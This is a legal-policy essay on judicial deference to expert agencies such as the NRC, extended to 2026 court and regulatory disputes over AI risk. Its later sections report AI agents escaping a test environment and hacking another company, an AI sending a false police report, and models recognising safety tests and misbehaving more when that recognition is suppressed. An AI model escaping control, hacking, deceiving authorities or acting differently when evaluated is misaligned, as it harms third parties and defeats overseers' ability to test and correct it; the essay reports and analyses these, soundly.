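| Schuck and Elliott | About 2,500 in the appeals courts, from selected years | 55% in 1965, 61% in 1975, 76% in 1984, 81% in 1985, 76% in 1988 |
| Barnett and Walker | 1,327 in the appeals courts that mention *Chevron*, 2003-13 | 71% |
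| Eskridge and Baer | Supreme Court, 1984-2006 | 69% |
| Stiglitz | About 25,000 in the appeals courts | 58% |
| Stiglitz | About 3,400 in the Supreme Court | 50% |

Barnett and Walker also found that agencies won about 20 percentage points more often when judges applied *Chevron* than when they applied a weaker standard. This gap may only reflect when judges choose to cite *Chevron*, rather than any effect of the standard, because a judge who disagrees with the agency can decide the case without mentioning it. Stiglitz avoided this problem by selecting cases by subject. His main difficulty is that agencies may respond to lenient courts by taking bolder positions, which would keep their success rate flat even if the law had changed a great deal. He cannot rule this out, but he points out that the rate did not jump in the first few years either, before agencies had much time to adapt.

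He suspects that the size of the courts matters more than the doctrine. A judge has one to four clerks, most of them recent graduates, and cannot work through every technical record from scratch, so agreeing with the agency takes less effort. When judges care enough to do the work, the doctrine is usually loose enough to let them rule against the agency. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote "Whew!" on the first page of the draft opinion in *Chevron*, perhaps relieved that he did not have to go further into a complicated air pollution case. Politics matters too. Strauss, in *Overseers or "The Deciders"?*, accepts the finding of Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein that judges' political outlook explains a significant part of what they decide.

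### What judges do with the science

Those figures all concern law or agency decisions in general. The evidence on science comes from people reading judicial opinions. Fisher, Pascual and Wagner (2015), in *Rethinking Judicial Review of Expert Agencies*, examined all fifteen cases in which someone challenged the science behind the EPA's national limits for common air pollutants. They first classified each scientific argument and how the judges dealt with it, but found no pattern and abandoned the method. They then tried a structured questionnaire, which mainly showed that judges handled similar disputes in very different ways.

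A third reading of the cases showed a change over time. In the first case, from 1972, neither the agency nor the court had criteria for judging the science. For the next three decades the judges improvised. Between 2006 and 2009 the EPA rebuilt its process and began to explain how it would weigh different kinds of studies. Judges could then check whether the agency had followed its own approach, and their review became closer and more coherent.

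The EPA also won more often, with courts upholding four of the nine standards they reviewed before 2010 and seven of the eight they reviewed from 2010 to 2014. One of the early defeats rested on a constitutional theory that the Supreme Court later rejected. Closer review therefore coincided with more wins for the agency, much as the NRC lost on spent fuel in 2012 and won in 2016 after doing the missing work. The numbers are small, though, and a pattern found on the third reading of fifteen cases needs testing on other cases. Fisher and colleagues also deliberately chose one of the best scientific programmes in the government, and one of them worked at the EPA.

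*Super Deference, the Science Obsession, and Judicial Review as Translation* (Meazell 2011) examines how courts have used O'Connor's sentence about the frontiers of science. *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright*, by the same scholar, now writing as Hammond, restates and updates the findings. Most courts that quote the sentence still examine the challenger's objections one by one, as they would have done without it. The Supreme Court did this in 1989, when it cited *Baltimore Gas* in a case about a dam and then worked through the disputed studies. By Hammond's count, it did not use the sentence again for decades, until *Seven County*.

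Some courts skip the examination, though Hammond's examples do not show how often. In 2023 a federal trial court gave "extreme deference" to the Army Corps of Engineers' choice of models without showing how the Corps had answered each of the EPA's concerns about them. The same year, the D.C. Circuit refused to defer in a case about lobster fishing and endangered whales. The fisheries agency lacked data on how many whales the fishing lines killed, so it made assumptions that favoured the whales, and it cited *Baltimore Gas*. The court held that the agency could not presume in the whales' favour. Hammond thinks the level of deference in *Baltimore Gas* would have been too much there, but that the court overcorrected, since Congress often relies on agencies to decide how cautious to be when data are lacking.

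The stated standard seems to be a poor predictor of who wins. Whether the agency has explained its decision is probably a better predictor, at least in scientific disputes.

### The case for deferring

The best argument for deference is that agencies know more about the science than judges do. In *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny*, Adler (2021) wants to limit deference but accepts that agencies employ scientists and engineers with years of experience of one kind of problem, and that judges have nothing comparable. A lawsuit widens the gap because judges see only the faults in a reactor assessment that the challenger's lawyers found useful, not the whole assessment. Fisher and colleagues call this habit of picking out faults "analytical opportunism". Any study of several thousand pages contains faults, and a judge who cannot tell a serious one from a trivial one may throw out good work.

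Another argument for deference is political accountability. Physics can't determine how much risk to accept from a reactor, and Congress gave that choice to officials who answer, at least indirectly, to voters. Federal judges serve for life, so voters can't remove a panel of three that rejects a level of risk the commissioners accepted.

Deference also makes the law more uniform. The German courts that studied reactor engineering for themselves in 1977 reached opposite conclusions. American courts are divided into circuits, and without deference one circuit might find a design safe enough and another might not. Finally, correcting an agency takes time, and the people who pay for the delay, such as electricity customers during the long shutdown at Three Mile Island, are often not in court.

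These are good reasons for judges not to estimate reactor safety themselves, but weaker reasons not to ask the agency how it made its estimate. Courts should respect the agency's expertise when the agency has used it. Congress gave the NRC its powers, but it also told courts to set aside arbitrary decisions. The argument from delay is about which remedy a court should choose, since it can send a decision back to the agency without cancelling it. Uniformity may be the most underrated of the four arguments, but one clear explanation from the agency promotes it better than a dozen courts each declining to examine the agency's reasoning.

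### Has deference become "no look" review?

Elliott (2021), in *Retiring "No Look" Judicial Review in Agency Cases Involving Science*, argues that many courts do decline to examine the science. He co-wrote the earliest count in the table, clerked for Bazelon, and served as general counsel of the EPA. In his view, O'Connor's sentence was a passing remark that was not needed to decide the case. No court has explained how being "most deferential" differs from ordinary deference, which is already lenient. Lower courts nevertheless turned the remark into a doctrine and dropped the words that limited it to predictions within an agency's special expertise.

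Elliott's main example is *Hayward v. Department of Labor* (2008). A man who had worked at a Department of Energy site died of cancer, and his widow claimed compensation. She had to show that radiation at work had more likely than not caused the disease, but a computer program estimated a probability below that threshold. She argued that his type of cancer was so rare that hardly anything else could explain it. The Fifth Circuit cited *Baltimore Gas* and ruled against her. Elliott says it did not analyse her argument.

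Her argument was not obviously a good one, because a cancer can be just as rare among people exposed to radiation, and what matters is how much the exposure raises the rate. The court did not answer her, though it could have explained this in two sentences without any training in physics. The fact that it could have done so tends to support Elliott.

He theorizes that this happens because judges earn the same salary however hard they work and many dislike reviewing science, so a doctrine that excuses them from it will be popular. He admits he cannot prove this, but it fits Stiglitz's account of overworked courts.

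Hammond's examples are the best reply, because they show that courts often quote the sentence without relying on it much. Elliott concedes that courts seem to apply the doctrine less often than they did in the 1980s. He quotes a 1987 survey by Andrew Siegel, which found that courts were then reviewing the NRC's decisions extremely narrowly. The rulings on Limerick in 1989 and on spent fuel in 2012 do not fit that description. However, the legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule argued in 2016 that the lenient approach was prevailing, and *Seven County* has since given judges a new reason to quote O'Connor. "No look" accurately describes some decisions, but it does not fairly describe the practice as a whole.

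Elliott proposes that judges review agency decisions more closely at the frontiers of science. He reasons that when evidence is thin, the decision depends more on policy and the science is more likely to change, so the agency should record what it believed and why. Judges are also most likely to make mistakes there. That would be a decisive objection if he wanted them to settle the science, but he mostly wants the agency to answer its critics and explain its decision in writing, which is close to Bazelon's position.

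### The science charade

When courts defer to science, agencies may present policy choices as scientific findings, a practice the law professor Wendy Wagner named the "science charade" in 1995. Suppose officials choose a limit for a toxic chemical because they think the remaining risk is worth bearing. Saying so would invite an argument about values, so they may instead say the evidence requires that limit, which judges will probably leave alone. This misleads the public about who made the choice and can also hide the choice from the court. The zero in Table S-3, a policy judgment entered among scientific figures, comes close to being an example.

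Within months of *Baltimore Gas*, Yellin warned that agencies might learn to move more and more of a decision into areas they could plausibly call the scientific frontier. He did not think judges could prevent this by separating the science from the rest of the decision. In a case about iron-mining waste in Lake Superior, a court hired its own medical expert to explain whether fibres in the drinking water endangered the people of Duluth. The expert ended up proposing how much proof should be enough to act on, which is a legal and moral question. Yellin also quoted a warning from Justice Douglas, who dissented in the Detroit reactor case, that expertise "can become a monster" if the law does not demand enough of agencies.

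Thomas McGarity, another law professor, agreed with Yellin that nobody can cleanly separate the science from the policy in such decisions, but he drew the opposite conclusion, that the agency should have the power to decide both. His argument has force, because somebody has to decide and the agency at least understands the science. But that doesn't justify the agency in failing to disclose which parts of a decision are science and which are policy. Even if the line is blurred, officials can usually say where their evidence stopped and what they assumed after that.

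Elliott adds that when he was at the EPA, from 1989 to 1991, the lawyer who wrote the official explanation of a rule was almost never in the room when the decision was made. Alfred Kahn, who chaired the board that awarded airline routes in the 1970s, called its published opinions "a work of fiction". Courts normally accept the stated reasons anyway. Elliott would at least let a judge find out whether the agency's own scientists had agreed. Judge Bork's worry in the Diablo Canyon case about frankness applies here too, but Elliott points out that the EPA has survived publishing the changes that White House economists make to its draft rules.

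The end of *Chevron* may have increased agencies' temptation to present policy choices as science. Aaron Nielson, a law professor writing for the Civitas Institute, warns that they may do this now that they can no longer win by offering a reasonable reading of a statute. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Professor Aaron Nielson on the Dangers of a Post-Chevron "Science Charade"* (2026) notes that he concedes hard-look review may limit this. Courts also give a good deal of deference to policy choices that an agency makes openly and within its powers, so pretending gains the agency less than the theory suggests, and a court that catches the pretence may strike down the rule.

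Adler's objection is narrower. He accepts deference to agency science in general, but not where a decision restricts a fundamental constitutional right or classifies people on suspect grounds such as race. The government normally has to justify such decisions to a sceptical court, and deference could let it avoid that burden by having an agency call the justification scientific. The best reply is that the agency's knowledge is still useful, because a virus or a reactor behaves the same way whether or not a right is at stake. A court can use that knowledge and still decide for itself whether the danger justifies the restriction. Reactor licensing seldom raises the problem, and even the constitutional claim in *Duke Power* did not lead to such sceptical review.

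### How independent is the nuclear regulator?

Much of the argument for deference assumes that the agency is expert and that its experts are free to say what they think. The AEC had the expertise. Yellin wrote that it combined scientific, engineering and managerial skills "of the highest order". But it was promoting the industry it regulated, and committed engineers made its decisions with little effective outside review. Later investigations found that it had neglected quality control and operator training. Frank Pittman was in a similar position in 1973, when he vouched for waste plans that he was responsible for making work.

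The NRC inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's job of licensing nuclear power but not its job of promoting it. Its five commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three can be from one party. The statute lets the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

That arrangement came under pressure in 2025. In February President Donald Trump ordered independent agencies to send their important rules to the White House for review. On 23 May he signed an order on reforming the NRC, as part of a plan to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050. In it he criticised the agency for guarding against remote risks without enough regard for the cost. He set an 18-month limit on decisions about new reactors and told the NRC to rewrite its regulations, with proposals due in nine months and final rules by November 2026. He also called for staff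 cuts, though not necessarily among those who license new reactors, and for reducing the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum the law requires.

On 13 June Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat and former chairman, without citing any of the grounds in the statute. The Supreme Court had upheld similar limits on removing members of another commission in 1935. But three weeks before Hanson's dismissal, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, it let the president keep members of two other independent boards out of office while their lawsuits continued. That order was provisional, but it made a quick return unlikely for a commissioner in Hanson's position.

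Supporters of the order have a reasonable case. The NRC can be slow, and Congress told it in 2024 to license reactors more efficiently. Excessive caution about nuclear power can also cause deaths if people burn coal instead, as Judge Wilkey observed in 1982. An elected president may surely tell an agency to hurry, because deadlines and priorities are policy. The democratic argument for deference is stronger when the president has set them openly.

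The argument from expertise gets weaker, however, especially where the order affects particular findings. The order directs the NRC to create a faster route for designs the Energy or Defense Department has tested, and not to revisit risks those departments have already addressed. The Department of Energy promotes nuclear power, so part of the safety case for a reactor it tested would again come from a promoter, as it did under the AEC. A court that deferred to the NRC on that part would be deferring to another agency's work.

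### When politicians overrule the staff

*When Is Expertise-Based Deference Warranted?* (2025), from Harvard Law School's Environmental and Energy Law Program, proposes that courts stop assuming that agency decisions rest on expertise. Before giving an agency extra deference, judges would ask whether the decision requires expertise, whether the agency still employs people who have it, and whether it consulted them. If officials departed from the experts' advice, judges would ask for a scientific reason. They would also check that an outsider could trace the agency's reasoning from the record.

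Its main example is the EPA's 2025 proposal to withdraw its finding that greenhouse gases endanger health. The EPA was losing more than 3,700 employees, almost 23% of its staff. It relied heavily on a draft report by five scientists the energy secretary had chosen, and it was unclear whether the EPA's own specialists had reviewed the report.

Courts have asked such questions before, though not routinely. The D.C. Circuit said in 1984 that agency expertise "deserves deference only when it is exercised". In 2007 the Ninth Circuit found that political concerns had improperly influenced a decision that should have rested on science, and rejected it. In 1980 judges found it "ironic" that an agency wanted deference to its expertise after hiring consultants because it lacked qualified staff. They still upheld the use of the consultants, since the agency had also exercised its own judgment.

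Counting employees is the weakest part of the proposal, because the total does not show whether an agency has the right specialists. An agency may still have the three seismologists it needs after losing a quarter of its staff, or have none when fully staffed. There is also the legal objection that Congress gave the power to license reactors to the commissioners, not to their staff, and commissioners may overrule their advisers, as they did over the Detroit reactor in 1956.

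Harvey Brooks's distinction in that case between describing a danger and deciding how much of it to accept suggests an answer. If commissioners accept the staff's estimate of a danger and decide to tolerate that danger, they have made a policy choice, and political direction is no reason for a court to defer less. If they change the estimate because the president wants a different one, the court no longer has a reason to defer to it. Wagner has pointed out that judges are "no less technically competent than political officials". The court should then apply ordinary hard-look review and ask for the evidence, without producing its own estimate.

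The order of May 2025 provides a good test of judicial deference because it tells the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which it calls flawed. The NRC's radiation limits rest on this model, which assumes that every dose of radiation, however small, adds proportionally to the risk of cancer. The evidence at very low doses is hard to interpret, and some scientists reject the model. In 2021 the NRC denied petitions to abandon it.

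A court reviewing a rule that departs from the model would need to know what had changed since 2021. If the NRC relied on new studies or a fresh analysis by its health physicists, the court should give it the usual deference. Deference might also be warranted if the commissioners said openly that the evidence is as uncertain as before but they now prefer to be less cautious, provided the statute allows it. The court should not defer if the NRC claimed that the science now shows low doses to be harmless and cited only the order as support.

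The paper recommends that agencies state in the record what technical capacity they had and how they used it. This would take little effort and would spare judges from holding hearings on scientists' qualifications. It would work less well if an agency's advisers had said little. Judges can compare the AEC's 1956 decision with its advisory committee's opinion only because the committee put its doubts in a letter, and a committee reduced to the legal minimum will probably write fewer such letters.

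## AI risk disputes now before courts and regulators

No US agency licenses advanced AI models as the NRC licenses reactors. Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that Congress has stopped short of regulating the technology, and President Trump has so far encouraged AI companies to police themselves. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests some models by agreement with their developers, but it cannot stop a release. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic under its existing consumer-protection powers, which do not include approving models. A US judge hearing a claim that an AI system endangers the public therefore usually has no official safety finding to accept or reject.

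### A suit to freeze the most advanced models

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, reports that they want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their most advanced systems on that date. They also want the judge to bar AI systems from running research aimed at more capable AI.

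The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they object to. Two are letting AI systems improve themselves recursively and building artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The other three are releasing systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers, and systems that can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance. To show an injury of their own, they say the dangers forced them to divert resources from other work.

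The hacking claim is the most conventional, because breaking into computers is already a crime and the plaintiffs can name victims. But computer-crime laws usually require intent, and a company whose test went wrong will argue that it had none. No California statute forbids companies from building an AI that matches human intelligence. To stop them, a judge would have to find the practice a nuisance or unfair, and one common test of unfairness requires weighing a practice's usefulness against its harm. The judge would then be deciding how much risk the public should bear, a decision Congress left to the AEC for reactors.

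Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment, reached the internet and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI took days to notice. The plaintiffs also cite unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report that an AI model sent to the Philadelphia police. The July incident is well documented. According to Hetzscholdt, OpenAI acknowledged it, the hacked company (Hugging Face) published its own findings, and outside researchers investigated parts of it.

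As evidence of the larger dangers, the plaintiffs quote the companies' leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Two days before the suit, Anthropic told investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Congress capped liability for nuclear reactors in 1957 because insurers were reluctant to cover them, but it has not capped liability for AI developers.

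Courts generally let plaintiffs use a company's own statements against it, so these warnings could count as evidence, but they are weak evidence for this order. Amodei's 25% is an informed opinion about the whole future of AI, like the confidence levels that Harvey Brooks gave for the Detroit breeder. A judge could not infer from it how much of the danger would come from the next model, or how much would remain if these five companies stopped and others continued.

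Hetzscholdt thinks the evidence of safety problems is substantial, but that the case for this injunction is much harder to make. He objects that the plaintiffs treat incomplete understanding of AI systems as if it were inability to control them. He points out that nobody can fully predict how aircraft or medicines will behave either, and people still use them because others assess and monitor the risks. The comparison is fair, but it also helps the plaintiffs, since companies need regulators' approval before selling either.

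No defendant had filed a response by 13 November, and no judge had ruled. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately answer reporters, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). California gives defendants 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so formal answers were not due before mid-December. One likely defence is that the question belongs to the legislature. California's appeals courts have let judges decline unfair-competition claims that would draw them into complex economic policy, including a 2001 dispute over how a health insurer paid for hospital care. That defence is less persuasive here because no agency already handles the problem.

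States are making narrower requests. Florida sued OpenAI in June under the state's unfair-practices law, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November. After Florida's filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. A judge who granted that order would have to decide what counts as aligned, and researchers have no agreed test for it.

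Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a separate antitrust suit, filed in September, which alleges that the four companies coordinated a slowdown that may have harmed paying subscribers. If both suits succeeded, one court would order a halt and another would penalise companies for agreeing to slow down. The orders would not strictly conflict, because antitrust law forbids agreements among competitors, not compliance with a court order. But without a regulator, nobody is responsible for deciding how fast development should go.

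### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the litigation over Claude, Anthropic's AI model, judges did have an official judgment about risk to review, but it concerned the risk to the military from one supplier, not the risk to the public. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's contracts prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). When the company refused to relax these terms, Secretary Pete Hegseth determined on 3 March 2026 that buying its AI presented a supply-chain risk to national security.

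The government did more than refuse to buy Anthropic's products. Trump and Hegseth ordered every federal agency to stop using them permanently and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic sued in two courts, which considered different statutes and reached opposite results.

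| | Federal trial court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on defence procurement | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 Act on supply-chain security |
| First ruling | For Anthropic, 26 March | Against Anthropic's request for a stay, 8 April |
| View of the government's evidence | "Slim" | "Ample support" |
| Final ruling | For Anthropic, late August | For the government, 25 September, by two votes to one |

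In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. At the argument in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas said it might not work as the government wanted. Both questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

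Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Katsas held that Hegseth had stayed within the 2018 Act and the Constitution because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. His reasoning resembles the German ruling on Wyhl more than *Baltimore Gas*, since it relies on the responsibility that a statute gives an official. An argument from the department's expertise would have been awkward, because the department did not build Claude and Anthropic presumably knows far more about how it behaves.

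In California, Judge Rita Lin examined the government's reasons for designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and rejected them. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). The July hearing had concerned whether the Department of War was punishing the company for speech that the First Amendment protects (Parloff, 2026, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*). A judge can decide that question without knowing how a language model works. Judge Adams made a similar point in the Three Mile Island case, writing that courts are no worse than agencies at judging honesty.

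The difference in scope explains part of the disagreement between the two courts. Judges have little basis for making the military keep a supplier whose product it distrusts. The ban on unrelated business is much harder to defend as a precaution, because a contractor that uses Claude for its own payroll does not put Claude into a weapon. But the courts also took very different views of how well the government had supported its claim of a risk.

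The CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. The worry is reasonable because all advanced AI models are unpredictable to some degree, so the department could exclude any of them if unpredictability is enough. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Anthropic was still weighing its options on the day of the ruling.

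### The European Commission

The European Union has a regulator with powers over AI models themselves, although it does not license them before sale either. The AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it presumes to be those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. These developers must notify the European Commission, test the models, assess and reduce "systemic risks", protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

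The European Commission's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that hacked outside organisations, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny cites. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers these incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, and some of the agents escaped during internal tests. The exclusion does not apply to "testing in real world conditions". The agents did reach real computers, but the Act defines such testing as a trial outside the laboratory to gather data, which does not describe an accident very well. The Commission would have a stronger case if the models were already on sale. EU judges would decide for themselves what the exclusion means.

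EU courts would be more deferential about whether a model is dangerous. When the Commission makes a complex technical assessment, they ask only whether it made a manifest error, misused its powers or clearly exceeded its discretion. A challenger has to bring enough evidence to make the assessment implausible. Three older cases show that this test is more demanding than it sounds.

In 1991 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned the European Commission's refusal to let a Munich university import a Japanese electron microscope free of duty. The Commission had refused because it thought a European company made an equivalent. The court ruled for the university partly because there was no evidence that the experts the Commission consulted knew enough chemistry and biology to judge whether the microscopes were equivalent.

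In 2002, Pfizer lost a challenge to an EU ban on an antibiotic in animal feed. EU governments had imposed the ban for fear that resistant bacteria would spread to people, although their scientific committee had advised that the evidence did not justify it. The lower EU court upheld the ban but ruled that officials may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, and that if they reject expert advice, they must give reasons of scientific quality comparable to that advice. In 2005, the Commission lost a merger case that depended on a prediction about how a company would behave. There, the Court of Justice added that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it can support the conclusion.

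An AI developer could use the Pfizer ruling to argue that a loss of human control is hypothetical. The hacking incidents would help the Commission answer that argument, at least for the kind of harm that has already happened. Fines get closer scrutiny, because the Act lets EU judges cancel, reduce or increase them.

### State disclosure laws

American states have mostly required AI developers to publish information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies with revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents,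 normally within 15 days. No official approves the framework or the model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

A California court enforcing SB 53 would therefore compare what a company did with what it promised, and would not have to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. A judge can manage that comparison, but the company chooses the standard, and a breach is hard to prove when the company promised little. Commissioner Asselstine's worry about Three Mile Island also applies, because the state depends on the company to report its own failures.

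New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have given courts a safety standard to apply, but still no agency finding to review. The governor negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law closer to California's. Connecticut's act of May 2026 protects whistleblowers who work on the most advanced models, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

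In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Such challenges depend on whether a state has interfered with interstate commerce or federal law, or has forced companies to speak. Judges could decide these questions without assessing how dangerous the models are.

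## Which parts of the nuclear reasoning apply to AI risk

Congress could still create an agency to license advanced AI models, and judges would then have to decide how far to accept its forecasts. Writers on AI policy have borrowed from nuclear history for years, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Most concern the early history of the bomb, strategy between rival states, or international bodies. A newer and more optimistic group covers domestic safety regulation. Some of these newer works use the NRC as a model for an AI regulator, and others draw on nuclear law for ways to assign liability or investigate accidents. One proposal would make developers show in advance that certain risks stay below fixed limits, as reactor owners must.

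Critics object to comparing AI with nuclear technology because AI is a general-purpose technology, software is harder to detect than uranium, and experts disagree about AI's dangers. Hatz replies that even a failed comparison can be useful, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is true, but it sets a low standard for usefulness and does not help a judge decide whether a precedent applies. Hatz's account of the domestic studies also leaves out what courts should do when somebody sues the regulator. Most of what the nuclear cases imply for AI therefore has to be inferred from the judges' reasoning.

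### The conditions behind deference

The list of conditions in this table is inferred, because no court has set out in one place when it will defer to a nuclear regulator. Two of the conditions, that the estimate has a limited purpose and that it is cautious elsewhere, come from Justice O'Connor's Supreme Court opinion in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983). She also relied on the NRC's disclosure of its doubts. The other conditions come from several cases.

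| Condition | Nuclear example | Advanced AI in the United States, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A statute delegates the choice | The NRC decides what protection is "adequate" | No such statute |
| The agency has its own experts | NRC staff and a statutory advisory committee | A federal centre tests some models, with the developers' consent |
| There is a public record | Thousands of pages on Table S-3 | Mostly reports that developers write about their own models |
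| The agency discloses its uncertainty | The NRC explained how water might reach the waste | Developers disclose some doubts, but no agency has to |
| The estimate has a limited purpose | Table S-3 did not choose a waste site | Weak, since a release decision usually settles the matter |
| Other parts of the estimate are cautious | Staff assumed that all the radioactive gases would escape | Doubtful, since tests can understate a danger |
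| Somebody can correct a mistake later | The NRC could stop licensing | Possible while the developer controls the model |

The most important difference from nuclear regulation is that AI has no equivalent statute. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that no federal agency has authority over what advanced models can do. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can write only voluntary standards. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress wrote to secure supplies for national defence. Mark and Scher think the Act would be a risky basis for restricting models. They have no doubt that the major questions doctrine would apply, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. An agency that tried to license models under an old statute could therefore lose for lack of clear authorization from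 Congress, before any judge considered the science.

Congress could supply the authority in one Act, and could let officials demand documents and run their own tests, as the EU has done. Making the tests reliable would be harder, because an AI model, unlike a reactor part, may behave differently when it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked them to identify which came from tests and which from real use. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and people scored 0.92. Anthropic reported that year that, in about 13% of transcripts from one automated audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5's output included comments that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Newer, more capable models are probably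 better at recognising tests.

O'Connor accepted that the NRC staff's overestimates of other releases could offset a possible leak of waste. A safety test that a model recognises may err in the opposite direction, by making the model look safer than it is. The nearest nuclear parallel is the false leak tests at Three Mile Island, which combined sound physics with bad measurements. An AI agency would need to explain how it had checked for this error before a court could reasonably treat its estimate as cautious.

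Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at about 5%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put it at 10% or more. Disagreement alone would not stop a court from deferring. In the 1989 dam case, the Supreme Court held that when specialists disagree, an agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts. But that rule assumes that the agency employs such experts. If the agency only repeated a developer's opinion, a court that deferred to the agency would in effect be deferring to the developer.

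Whether a mistake can be corrected depends on how a developer releases a model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can restrict it or switch it off. Once the company publishes the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, anyone can keep a copy. Hatz reports that one of the reviewed studies, by Girish Sastry and colleagues, found no direct nuclear parallel for this. A judge should therefore be slower to accept a thin forecast about a published model, because the agency cannot recall the model if the forecast proves wrong.

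### Deference protects whoever decides

The doctrine of deference applies whether or not a regulator considers a technology dangerous, though people who want courts to trust an AI regulator usually imagine one that shares their view of the danger. Deference helped the NRC license reactors despite doubts about waste, and it would equally help an agency that refused to license an AI model despite doubts about whether the model was dangerous. The Food and Drug Administration won its e-cigarette case in 2025 after rejecting applications. In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court applied the same test to an agency that was removing a safety rule. Anyone deciding how much judges should defer ought to decide before knowing who will run the agency, especially since a new president can change its direction within months.

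Other parts of the law are less even-handed, and many favour the developer. A company that is refused a licence can sue, because it was a party to the proceeding and has an obvious injury. A member of the public who fears the model may be neither a party nor obviously injured. If the agency does nothing, courts will rarely intervene, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that an agency's decision not to enforce a statute is generally beyond review.

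The company may also have a constitutional argument. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. They expect courts to allow licensing even if it restricts speech, provided that the agency has clear standards, decides promptly, and bears the burden of justifying a refusal. An agency might therefore have to prove its case when it refuses a license, but only show that it acted reasonably when it grants one. Mark and Scher do not draw this comparison, but it follows from the safeguards they describe.

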